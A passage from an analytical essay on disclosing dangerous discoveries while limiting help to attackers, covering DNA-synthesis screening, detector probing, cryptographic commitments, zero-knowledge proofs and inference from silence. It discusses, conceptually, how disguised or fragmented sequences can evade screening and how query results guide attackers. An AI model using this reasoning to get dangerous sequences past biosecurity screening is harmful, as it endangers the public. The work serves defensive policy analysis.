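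General measures are a poor substitute in an emergency. Refitting buildings takes years, and respirators don't protect against poison in food or on a door handle, as in Salisbury. In the medical AI case, clean air might not help either, depending on how the materials reach the victims. If the AI recommended only general measures, it might keep the dangerous information secret but leave almost everyone exposed.

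A medicine that works against a whole class of threats is often the better compromise. The antidotes in the Salisbury ambulances did not identify Novichok, and unlike building ventilation, they could help someone who had already been poisoned. An AI that knew of one dangerous virus could work on a drug against its whole family and truthfully tell regulators that this was the drug's purpose. But the drug might work less well against the virus that most concerned the AI, and attackers would learn which family to look at.

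## Can a detector be shared without helping attackers evade it?

Vaccines and antidotes protect people once an attack is under way, but a detector can stop it earlier. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, compare orders with a list of dangerous genes and refuse to fill any that match unless the customer has permission. Outsiders may learn what such a detector looks for (list leakage), or they may submit test queries and learn from the results whether a particular attack would get through (query leakage).

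Encryption can largely prevent list leakage but not query leakage, because somebody has to act on the detector's answer. A DNA company must know whether to fill an order, and the customer learns the answer from whether it arrives. An attacker can therefore learn that a design passes, and can use it without knowing why it passed.

Suppose an attacker can disguise a harmful design in many ways, and the detector misses 2 per cent of the disguises. If the attacker sends one without testing it, the chance of success is 2 per cent. Private tests don't make the detector less accurate, but they let the attacker send only a disguise that has already passed. If the results are independent, the chance of finding at least one such disguise in *n* tests is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 87 per cent for 100 tests. The first success takes 50 tests on average.

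Query leakage does little harm if whatever passes the detector is harmless. Someone could test a carbon monoxide alarm all day, but air that never sets it off contains too little of the gas to poison anyone quickly. DNA screening mostly lacks this protection because it looks for resemblance to known dangers, and a gene might be dangerous without resembling any of them.

### How SecureDNA hides its list

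Screening DNA orders means comparing two sets of data that both need protection. A customer's order may be a valuable trade secret, and a list of dangerous sequences could help someone avoid detection or choose a weapon. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation. It checks orders against the list without showing either side the other's data.

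SecureDNA's developers first cut each controlled sequence into short overlapping pieces. For some pieces they add variants that would probably still work, and they remove any piece that also occurs in harmless organisms. An order that contains one of the remaining pieces is suspect.

The obvious way to hide the pieces is to store only a one-way fingerprint of each. But the genomes of most known pathogens are public, so anyone with the fingerprints could compute the fingerprint of every plausible piece and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the calculation would stop outsiders from doing this, but not whoever held the key. SecureDNA therefore gives the key to separate computers called keyservers. In simplified form, the process has four steps:

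1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into pieces and turns each piece into a number, *x*. It disguises *x* by raising it to a random secret power, *r*, and sends *xʳ* to the keyservers.
2. The keyservers raise this to their own secret power, *k*, and return *xʳᵏ*. They can't recover *x* because they don't know *r*.
3. The company's software removes *r*, which leaves *xᵏ*. This is the piece's fingerprint, and the company could not have computed it alone because it doesn't know *k*.
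4. The software sends the fingerprint to a database of hazard fingerprints made with the same *k*. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

The arithmetic uses elliptic curves, on which removing a power is easy for someone who knows the power and infeasible for anyone else. No single keyserver holds the key *k*, which is split into shares among five of them. Any three can do the calculation together, but two can learn nothing about the key. The shares change every week or two, so a thief would have to control three keyservers at about the same time.

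The keyserver operators learn nothing about the order. The database operators learn its length, which hazard fingerprints it matched, and possibly whether two customers ordered the same piece of DNA. The DNA company learns whether the order matched.

No single person or organisation needs to know the whole list, and Baum and colleagues suggest that countries could one day screen for new threats without publicly acknowledging them. An AI that knew of a dangerous gene could likewise add its fingerprints to the list. This would be close to ideal asymmetric disclosure, because every participating company would then refuse to make the gene, but none would learn what it was.

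Nobody seems to have tried this yet. In an earlier version of the paper, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) noted that every hazard in the database was already public. A secret entry would also leak some information whenever it blocked an order, because a customer refused over a sequence that matched no public hazard would learn that somebody secretly considered it dangerous. And if the AI made a mistake, or deliberately blocked harmless research, outsiders would struggle to tell from a fingerprint.

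### What encryption leaves exposed

SecureDNA offers no protection against a DNA company that doesn't use it. Baum and colleagues assume that companies want to avoid making dangerous sequences, because no software can stop a company from ignoring a screening result and making the sequence anyway. Members of the main industry consortium screen voluntarily and account for an estimated 80 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA production.

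The keyservers also cap the number of pieces they process at roughly what real DNA production could require, so that nobody can reconstruct the list by submitting every plausible piece. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, an outside audit, found that an adversary could get around the limits under certain conditions, though it did not break the cryptography.

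Even if the limits worked perfectly, they would do much less to prevent query leakage. Reconstructing a list takes an enormous number of requests, but the attacker in the earlier example needed about 50. A large DNA company legitimately screens far more than 50 pieces every day.

SecureDNA's protected variants should make it harder for attackers to find disguises. But the developers protect only some pieces this way, and they warn that an attacker who knew which ones could evade screening. The design only partly meets Shannon's condition that a defence should survive an enemy who understands it, because it depends on a secret that an attacker could gradually uncover by querying the system.

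### The Paraphrase study

The best evidence on how well disguises work comes from the Microsoft-led study of DNA screening (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025). Most screening tools looked for sequences similar to known hazards. The team used AI to change the sequences of harmful proteins while largely preserving their shapes and the active parts that do the damage. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence.

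Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team produced roughly 76,000 designs from 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through screening software. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the rewritten ones. According to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, one tool caught only about 23 per cent of the variants. After most suppliers updated their software, average detection reached 72 per cent.

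That still sounds alarming, and it is hard to reconcile with WBHM's report that the updated software missed only a small fraction. The two figures probably cover different sets of variants. Many of the 76,000 designs had changed too much to be likely to work as toxins, and missing those matters less than missing the ones that might. The team made none of the proteins, so the study could not show which designs would be harmful.

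The study involved an embargo, but it is the closest existing case of AI-related asymmetric disclosure in biology. The researchers published what Bostrom calls an idea hazard and withheld the data hazards.

Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to withhold. Some urged full openness so that others could repeat and extend the work, and some wanted restraint. Microsoft describes the resulting compromise, under which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use. Those who pass expert review sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

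The arrangement avoids some of the trouble over botulinum "type H", when other laboratories had no agreed way to get the sequence. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes, and Microsoft has funded an endowment to keep the programme running. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. But the committee still has to judge strangers' intentions from their applications, and an approved researcher could leak the files.

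Jacob Beal, who worked on the updated software, asked early in the project whom the team could safely tell. The team reasoned that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. That rule makes sense because telling such people adds little to what they could find out themselves. It also implies that once the idea was public, hiding the designs would not delay a malicious expert for long.

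The records of which designs each tool flagged may be more sensitive than the designs themselves, because they are in effect the answers to a huge number of queries. An attacker who obtained them could skip the testing and start with the designs that passed, at least until the tools were updated.

### What the 2026 follow-up found

An attacker could also break a disguised gene into fragments and order them separately. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four updated tools against this tactic in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They split 5,505 sequences, most of them AI-written variants, into about 700,000 fragments, and also split 1,036 harmless sequences to measure false alarms.

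Two of the tools worked well without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous fragments, and a fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that updated screening works against the protein-design tools in wide use. They also cite laboratory experiments with harmless proteins, which suggest that current AI may not be able to change a protein enough to escape the updated software while keeping the protein functional. If so, DNA screening already has some of the carbon monoxide alarm's advantage.

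The test used only AI-written variants that at least three of the four original tools had already flagged when whole. The study therefore shows that fragmentation doesn't hide most detectable variants, but provides little evidence about variants the tools had missed. Several of its authors work for companies that make the screening tools or sell DNA, and outsiders must apply to IBBIS for the detailed data. Wittmann and colleagues expect similarity-based screening to become less effective as protein design improves.

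Other work from 2026 is more critical of the whole approach. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that screening should predict what a protein does, whatever it resembles, and proposes starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* objects that someone could in theory build something harmful without any sequence from a known pathogen, so no list of pathogens would be enough. It adds that a fix will probably require the same kind of AI that is undermining the lists. According to Wittmann and colleagues, no screening tool that predicts function is ready for routine use.

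### When a detector can guide an attacker

A tool that predicted function would reduce list leakage, since it would need no list of particular threats, but it could make query leakage worse. An attacker who queries a similarity-based tool learns only whether a design would pass, and still has to find out whether it works. A tool that predicted harm would help with that too, because the attacker could use it to search for the most harmful design, then try to have it made by a company that doesn't screen.

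Drug researchers have shown how easily a safety tool can be used to design harmful substances. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported on software that proposed new molecules and scored them as possible medicines, normally marking down any that a model predicted would be toxic. When they made it favour predicted toxicity instead, it produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours. The researchers did not publish the structures.

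The toxicity model had been built to keep patients safe, but its score could steer a search towards poisons as well as away from them. This doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon this way, because the candidates were predictions that a chemist would still have had to make and test. Urbina's team also controlled the software and could change what it rewarded. Someone who could only send molecules to a server and read the results would search more slowly.

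How much this slows an attacker depends on what the server returns. Suppose a design has 20 features, each with two possible settings, and the detector passes it only if all 20 are right. If the detector reports how many are wrong, the attacker can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that help, and finish within 21 queries. If it reports only "pass" or "fail", the attacker has to guess among about a million combinations and needs more than 500,000 tries on average. Real detectors are rarely this strict, but the example shows why a pass/fail answer reveals less than a score. However, honest users also lose the explanation they would need to contest a mistake.

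### Making probing harder

Keeping the detector on a server makes the other restrictions possible, because anyone with a private copy can test it unnoticed and without limit. Baum and colleagues consider screening insecure when it runs on the DNA-printing machine itself. They say stronger guarantees for such machines require hardware enforcement, such as tamper-resistant controls that prevent printing until a valid answer arrives. The drawbacks of keeping the detector on a server are that production depends on the servers and outside experts can't freely examine the detector for weaknesses.

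The same approach can restrict the tools that attackers would use to create disguises. Baum and colleagues suggest offering protein-design software through servers that record hazardous designs, so that screening systems can recognise them later. This would not restrict capable design software that people have already downloaded.

Limiting queries works best when the operator knows who is asking. In the earlier example, an attacker who loses access after three flagged designs has about a 6 per cent chance of finding one that passes, compared with 87 per cent after 100 tests. But someone with 20 stolen or borrowed identities gets 60 tests, which raises the chance to 70 per cent. Operators also have to share what they see. Baum and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 DNA companies shipped fragments of a dangerous virus because none of them could tell that others were supplying the rest.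 SecureDNA can log which hazardous fragments have been ordered from different companies without learning who ordered them.

Cutting off everyone who triggers three alarms would be unfair to vaccine researchers, who order dangerous sequences for good reasons. Baum and colleagues expect about 50 legitimate requests of this kind a day worldwide. SecureDNA lets a laboratory's biosafety officer approve a researcher in advance for particular organisms, and it notifies the officer and the head of the laboratory when the researcher places such an order.

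Checking customers also helps when the detector misses something, because the risk depends on who is ordering and why, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out. An insider with genuine credentials would still pass the checks. Scientists without a well-known institution behind them, however, may struggle to prove their good intentions, so NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends stricter checks only for riskier tools and a balance between security and fair access.

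Delayed answers are less useful on their own. If each answer takes a week, an attacker who has to run 50 tests one after another needs nearly a year. An attacker who can submit all 50 at once waits only a week, so a delay needs a cap on the number of unanswered requests. A delay does give staff time to investigate a suspicious order before the customer learns anything is wrong, much as Swire's hidden camera works until its owner acts on what it records. But honest researchers would have to wait too, and one of SecureDNA's attractions is that it normally returns a decision faster than most web pages load.

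These restrictions suit DNA orders because fairly few companies do the screening and many of their customers belong to institutions that can vouch for them. They would work much less well for a detector meant for everybody. If the medical AI released a home test for its secret poison, an attacker could buy the test and adjust the poison until the result came back negative. The AI could share the test safely only if the test reacted to the property that makes the poison deadly, so that any version it missed would also be harmless.

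## Can a danger be proved to exist without showing how it works?

People may ignore a warning if they have no reason to believe it. Kaminsky convinced two sceptics by explaining his DNS flaw to them privately. He might not have needed to if he could have proved to every administrator that the flaw was real without describing it. Cryptographers have tools that come close to allowing such proofs, though they work better for software and mathematics than for poisons and germs.

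### Sealed reports

The simplest tool shows that somebody held a particular document on a particular date. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in a program, writes a report on it, and runs the report through a hash function, a fingerprinting algorithm of the same kind as SHA-1. The AI publishes only the resulting string of letters and digits, which cryptographers call a commitment. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the report. Once users have installed a fix, the AI publishes the report, and anyone can compute its fingerprint and check that it matches the string. Changing a single comma in the report would give a different string.

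Short secrets need extra protection, because outsiders could fingerprint every plausible text and look for a match, as they could with a plain list of DNA fingerprints. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, and to reveal the number along with the text.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used commitments in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so they could describe most of them only vaguely or not at all. They published fingerprints of more than a dozen hidden reports and exploits, including attacks on web browsers and the Linux kernel. Anthropic promised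 to reveal the specifics after a fix was in place. Carlini and colleagues also set a deadline of 135 days after reporting each flaw to the people responsible for the software, which was 20 August for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement.

The fingerprints proved very little in April because, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the hidden files "could be empty". The few flaws that developers had already fixed were better evidence, since anyone could examine them. Anthropic had also hired security specialists to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases.

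The fingerprints stop Anthropic from later swapping in a more impressive flaw that it found in June. They also let outsiders notice if Anthropic never reveals the flaw behind one. Otherwise, someone could seal a thousand predictions, reveal only the ten that came true, and appear to be good at predicting.

A commitment suits a secret that will eventually be safe to reveal. A software flaw becomes much less dangerous once most people have installed the fix, but the medical AI's poison would stay dangerous for as long as anyone remained unprotected. If the AI could never open its commitment, waiting would give people no more reason to believe it.

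### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can convince people straight away without anyone ever having to reveal the secret. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. A colour-blind man suspects that they are the same, and his friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red. He holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Her repeated correct answers convince him that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red, because she only told him whether he had swapped them, which he already knew.

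Computers can prove much more complicated claims, as long as a computer could check the claim if it had the secret. Many software flaws meet that condition, because a computer can run the program and see whether it misbehaves. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, wanted to help analysts with a familiar dilemma. An analyst who announces a flaw puts users at risk, but one who tells only the software's maker may find that the maker ignores the report. Their tool, also called Cheesecloth, works roughly as follows:

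1. It translates the program, which is public, into instructions for a very simple imaginary computer.
2. It runs those instructions on the analyst's attack, which stays secret, and records every step.
3. It builds a long list of conditions that a record can meet only if each step follows correctly from the one before and the program does something it never should, such as using memory it has already given up.
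4. The analyst gives a zero-knowledge proof of having a record that meets all the conditions.

Cuéllar and colleagues tested this on old versions of three pieces of software. An attacker could make two of them, the graphics libraries GRIT and FFmpeg, write outside their allotted memory. The third, OpenSSL, contained Heartbleed, a notorious flaw that let outsiders read private data from web servers. Heartbleed needed a new method because existing tools for tracking private data raise an alarm if a program might leak it, whereas a proof has to show that the program does.

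All three flaws were already public, so nobody had to decide whether to act on the proofs alone. A proof of an undisclosed flaw would also reveal the program at fault and the general type of flaw. For PHP2Shell, that could have given away as much as the hint that reached Chainguard. The tests also required the two sides to exchange messages, which suits an analyst dealing with one sceptical company better than it suits a public warning.

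A proof of this kind could not show that the medical AI's poison kills people, because that depends on how human bodies react as well as on calculation. The AI could at most prove that a secret recipe scores as lethal on a public computer model of toxicity, and that result would be only as reliable as the model.

### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026 Google Quantum AI used a zero-knowledge proof to back up its claim of a new attack while withholding the details, apparently for the first time. The attack was on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies and much internet traffic. A bitcoin owner signs payments with a private key, and others check the signatures with a matching public key. Ordinary computers cannot feasibly work out the private key from the public one, but a large enough quantum computer could with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994.

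Nobody has built a quantum computer that large. Defenders can switch to post-quantum cryptography, which experts believe would withstand one, but moving everybody's software over will take years. They therefore need to know how large a machine the attack would require. The two main measures are the number of logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and the number of Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes.

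In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Google researcher Craig Gidney recounts finding a way in 2025 to cut the resources the attack needs about tenfold. He had published similar improvements before, but this time he met objections, and the zero-knowledge proof was the eventual compromise.

On 31 March, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced two versions of the attack in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The most efficient earlier design needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many logical qubits. Google estimated that a future machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate, could run either version in minutes. If the machine did half the work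 in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a new block of transactions, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it went through.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) give Google's reasons for withholding the design. They argue that quantum computers are now close enough that criminals or hostile states could eventually use a detailed design. They compare their secrecy to an embargo on a software flaw that will take unusually long to fix. But Google didn't want to stay silent, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may see no urgency in protecting themselves.

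A cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that somebody could soon break the currency might do real damage. Google therefore wanted outsiders to be able to check its numbers.

This is an unusual form of asymmetric disclosure, because the countermeasure was already public and Google was trying to give people a reason to use it. Google wanted to raise the uptake *u* in the first section's inequality without raising the attackers' chance *q*.

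### What 9,024 tests can show

Google's proof covers one part of the attack, which accounts for most of the work. Public keys are points on a curve, and a rule for "adding" two points gives a third. Google proved that it had a circuit (a fixed list of operations) that performed this addition correctly in 9,024 tests, using at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. A second proof covered a circuit with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

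Readers can work out the cost of the full attack from these figures. It needs 28 point additions, each with another 196,608 gates for looking up stored values, and 16 more qubits. For the circuit with fewer qubits, that gives

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates

and 1,191 qubits, which is within the announced limits of 90 million and 1,200.

Google generated the tests from the circuit's contents to show that it hadn't picked easy ones, so any change to the circuit would change the tests. A checking program ran the tests, counted the circuit's operations and published a fingerprint of the circuit as a commitment. The zero-knowledge proof shows that this program ran correctly and that the circuit passed. Outsiders can read the program and see the result, but they can't see the circuit.

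A circuit that gave the wrong answer for 1 per cent of inputs would have less than a one in 10³⁹ chance of passing all 9,024 tests. One that was wrong for 0.1 per cent would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, so someone could keep making trivial changes to it until they got a set of tests that it passed. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with the same number of tests, in which participants did search for favourable sets. This doesn't undermine Google's warning, because Shor's algorithm tolerates a small share of wrong additions, and the tests only had to rule out a circuit that was wrong often enough to spoil the attack.

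### A better proof, and a false one

About two weeks after the announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat both of Google's on every measure. It claimed a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million total operations instead of 17 million, and no Toffoli gates. Google's own software accepted it. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the firm had exploited bugs in Google's checking program. The circuit actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates and was not a valid quantum circuit. Google fixed the bugs, and the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims.

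Few experts would have believed that an attack could use no Toffoli gates, but someone dishonest could have forged a proof with a more plausible number. So until the repair, the proof could not have protected the public if Google had wanted to exaggerate. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the need for trust. People have to trust the programming language, the compiler and the proof system instead of a few experts on quantum circuits.

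Those layers have bugs too. In *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026) examined six leading systems for proving that a program ran correctly and found 14 previously unknown bugs. Some could have allowed forged proofs, and the developers have since fixed all 14. The recipient of a forged proof may be unable to detect it, because it passes the same check as an honest one. The Zcash flaw that Gabizon found in 2018 was dangerous for the same reason.

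Trail of Bits was able to find the bugs in Google's checking program because Google had published the program with thorough instructions. Any discloser could publish its checker while keeping the attack secret, and outsiders could then at least find faults in the checker.

The proof by Babbush and colleagues has a weakness with no software fix. They point out that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge it.

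### Sixty-two days

On 1 June, 62 days after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). It describes circuits of almost the same size as Google's, and the code is public.

The contest that Long and colleagues describe then went further. More than 100 people and their AI agents worked on a slightly easier version of the task and built on one another's entries. By 26 July they had more than halved Google's figure for qubits multiplied by gates. A version adapted to the full attack, which fails on about 0.2 per cent of inputs, also came in below Google's figures:

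| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Inria, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Inria, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest, adapted version | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The teams counted resources in slightly different ways, so small differences in the table mean little. Improvements continued after July. In November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited a design claimed to need only 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates for the whole attack, compared with 70 million in Google's version with the fewest gates.

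Nobody appears to have recovered Google's circuit from the proof, so the zero-knowledge part seems to have worked. But the main idea was already in the team's earlier research. The step that takes the most computation in adding two points is a multiplication, and some of the same researchers had described a more compact way to multiply in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher took his central idea from earlier work of this kind. His circuit runs Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others, keeps only a compact record of the steps, and then replays that record to do the multiplication.

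Gidney writes that his team knew anyone could work out what the proofs concealed by reading its previous papers, and had not expected the secret to last the year. Different quantum circuits share many parts, so keeping the attack secret would also have meant withholding useful work on other problems. The team's earlier publications had already put the attack within easy reach, like a ball tied by a short string to one already drawn from Bostrom's urn of discoveries.

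The circuit sizes Google published also helped rivals. Trail of Bits noted that one established method for the hardest step needs 512 extra qubits just to make the calculation reversible. Google's totals were too small to include them, so anyone using that method would have to find a way to do without them. An expert could therefore learn which problem was worth working on without seeing any of the circuit.

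### Should Google have published the circuits?

Gidney now thinks so, and he gives three reasons why a zero-knowledge proof is a poor way to keep this kind of secret:

- Announcing a solution and refusing to share it attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and wide interest could easily increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. He mentions one contest that began as a direct result of Google's paper.
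- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to help someone find it. The mathematician George Dantzig famously solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.
- The proof reveals who has the secret, and therefore whom to threaten. Gidney thinks it would be "idiotic" to publish such a proof if quantum computers could already run the attack and nobody else knew how.

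Coercion would still be a risk for an AI, though not through threats of physical violence. Thieves could try to steal the model, and a government could order its owner to hand over the information it contains.

It is hard to tell how much Google's announcement sped up the rediscovery. A Chinese team published its own work on reducing the number of qubits within days of the announcement, so the team must have started earlier. As with Meltdown, several groups may already have been close to the result.

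The arguments about attention and knowing that a solution exists also apply to announcing the result without a proof. A bare claim from a respected team would have attracted rivals too, although more people might have doubted it. These arguments therefore support silence as well as openness. Gidney prefers openness because he believes defenders need to know what resources attacks require.

A bank or cryptocurrency developer deciding when to change its cryptography needs to know how large a quantum computer to worry about, but not how the circuit multiplies. From 31 March, the proof gave them figures backed by some evidence, while attackers had no blueprint for two months. The open circuits later came close to those figures.

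A two-month delay was too short to do much good, however. Google's target for moving to post-quantum cryptography is 2029, and no existing machine could have run the circuits that spring. Secrecy would have hindered attackers only if it had lasted until somebody built a large enough quantum computer. Meanwhile, other researchers could not examine or improve the design. Ivezic (2026) argues in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that security teams could rely on the numbers only once the open circuits had confirmed them. That seems too harsh on the proof, but the forgery in April had given people a good reason to wait.

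Google's approach would make more sense for a secret that was further from published work, if defenders could act quickly. Outsiders took about three years to publicly explain SHA-0's flaw, even though they could see the fix. If an AI found an attack that depended on several unpublished ideas, others might take as long to work it out, and a proof could persuade people to use that time. But other AI systems would also learn from the proof that the attack was possible, and could start looking for it.

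### Can cryptography hide the fix as well?

A flaw that has been proved to exist still has to be repaired, and attackers can find it by comparing the program before and after the repair. Cryptographers have studied whether program obfuscation, which scrambles code, could hide the flaw completely. An obfuscated program must behave exactly like the original but reveal as little as possible about how it works.

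In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can hide everything about every program except its behaviour. They also defined weaker goals, including differing-inputs obfuscation, which suits patches well. Suppose a program has an old version with a flaw and a new version of the same size without it. A differing input makes the two versions behave differently. For a security fix, it is usually an input that triggers the flaw.

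If nobody can feasibly find an input that makes the old and new versions of a program give different outputs, even with both originals to study, then differing-inputs obfuscation guarantees that nobody can feasibly tell the obfuscated versions apart. An attacker who received an update could not tell whether it contained the fix.

Most patches don't meet the condition. The program in the earlier example mishandles file names longer than 200 characters. Anyone who gives the original and patched versions a name that long will see the difference, no matter how well the company has scrambled the code, because obfuscation has to preserve what the program does.

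The guarantee could apply to a back door that opens only for a long random password, if the program stores just the password's fingerprint. Comparing the original versions would show that the company had removed a back door, but wouldn't reveal the password. Obfuscation could also hide the back door's existence. An ordinary patch would already keep the password secret, so obfuscation would mainly protect the company from embarrassment and unwanted attention.

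Even this limited guarantee depends on unproven assumptions. In 2014 Sanjam Garg and colleagues showed that differing-inputs obfuscation for all programs, in its most general form, cannot exist if another kind of obfuscation that they considered plausible does. The same year, Elette Boyle, Kai-Min Chung and Rafael Pass showed that the guarantee can rest on a weaker tool, indistinguishability obfuscation, if the two versions differ on only a few inputs. This tool has to make two programs look alike only if they are the same size and always behave identically. The file-name flaw would fail the few-inputs test too, because a vast number of long names trigger it.

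In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard. One of those problems involves elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer would break their construction. Known methods are far too slow for ordinary software. If they ever became fast enough, a company that wanted to hide which updates contained security fixes would have to obfuscate every release, and outsiders could no longer read the code its users run to look for other flaws.

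## What do silence and a refusal to explain give away?

Someone who withholds every detail of an attack can still reveal that it exists. Gidney came to believe that this alone had helped Google's rivals, and a short calculation shows how much it can help.

### The value of knowing that a flaw exists

Suppose an attacker needs a day to examine each of the 1,024 components in the earlier program. Finding a flaw would be worth 5,000 days of work to this attacker, who sees only a 5 per cent chance that the program has one. The average benefit of a full search would be worth 250 days of work, but the search would take about 998 days on average, because 95 times out of 100 the attacker would examine every component and find nothing, so it isn't worth starting. If the company then lets slip that a flaw exists, but not where, the attacker can expect to gain the full 5,000 days' worth of benefit after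 an average search of 512.5 days.

The attacker doesn't need certainty. If *p* is the chance that a flaw exists, a full search breaks even when

5,000 × *p* = 512.5 × *p* + 1,024 × (1 − *p*)

which makes *p* about 19 per cent. A clue that is 4.3 times as likely to appear when there is a flaw as when there isn't would raise the attacker's estimate from 5 per cent to that level.

Attackers won't search for a flaw without some reason to think it exists. Silence or a refusal to explain can give them that reason, even though it provides very little mutual information. An attacker who sees a 5 per cent chance of a flaw has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether it exists, compared with 10 bits about where it would be.

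An attacker with a tool that examines 100 components a day, by contrast, breaks even at a chance of about 0.2 per cent. That attacker would already be searching at 5 per cent, so learns little of use from the slip. Hiding a flaw's existence therefore protects mainly against people for whom searching takes a lot of effort, and AI is reducing that effort. Even a fast attacker has to choose which program to search, though, and the name "PHP" was reportedly enough for Chainguard.

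### The missing fission papers

The best-known example of someone correctly inferring a secret from silence is Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. In 1942, while serving in the army, he noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from foreign scientific journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. In the popular version, found in, for example, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the army recalled him from the front the next year, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

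Historians give the letter less weight. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, wrote that it was "not clear" whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Spies had already told Moscow much more. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), a spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that a British report on how to build one arrived the following month and lay unused. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a research project on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. An archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, credits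 both the intelligence and prodding by Soviet scientists.

Soviet physicists had also learned a great deal while the West was still publishing. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, drew largely on research published abroad to argue for military use of atomic energy, more than a year before Flyorov's letter. In 1940 Peierls had wondered whether to publish a paper on calculating how much uranium a chain reaction needs. He published it, and two Soviet physicists used it to estimate that a bomb would take about 10 kilograms.

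The silence revealed that a project existed, but continuing to publish would probably have revealed something worse. Flyorov could notice the gap because the papers had been appearing regularly and he knew who should have been writing them. An AI that answered questions about a subject for years, then stopped the day after it made a discovery, would leave the same kind of gap.

### What Hiroshima told other governments

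The destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 proved to everybody that an atomic bomb worked, but it didn't give them the idea. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that physicists in several countries had been following the same lines of research, and that four governments made decisions about a bomb during the war. Germany essentially decided against one.

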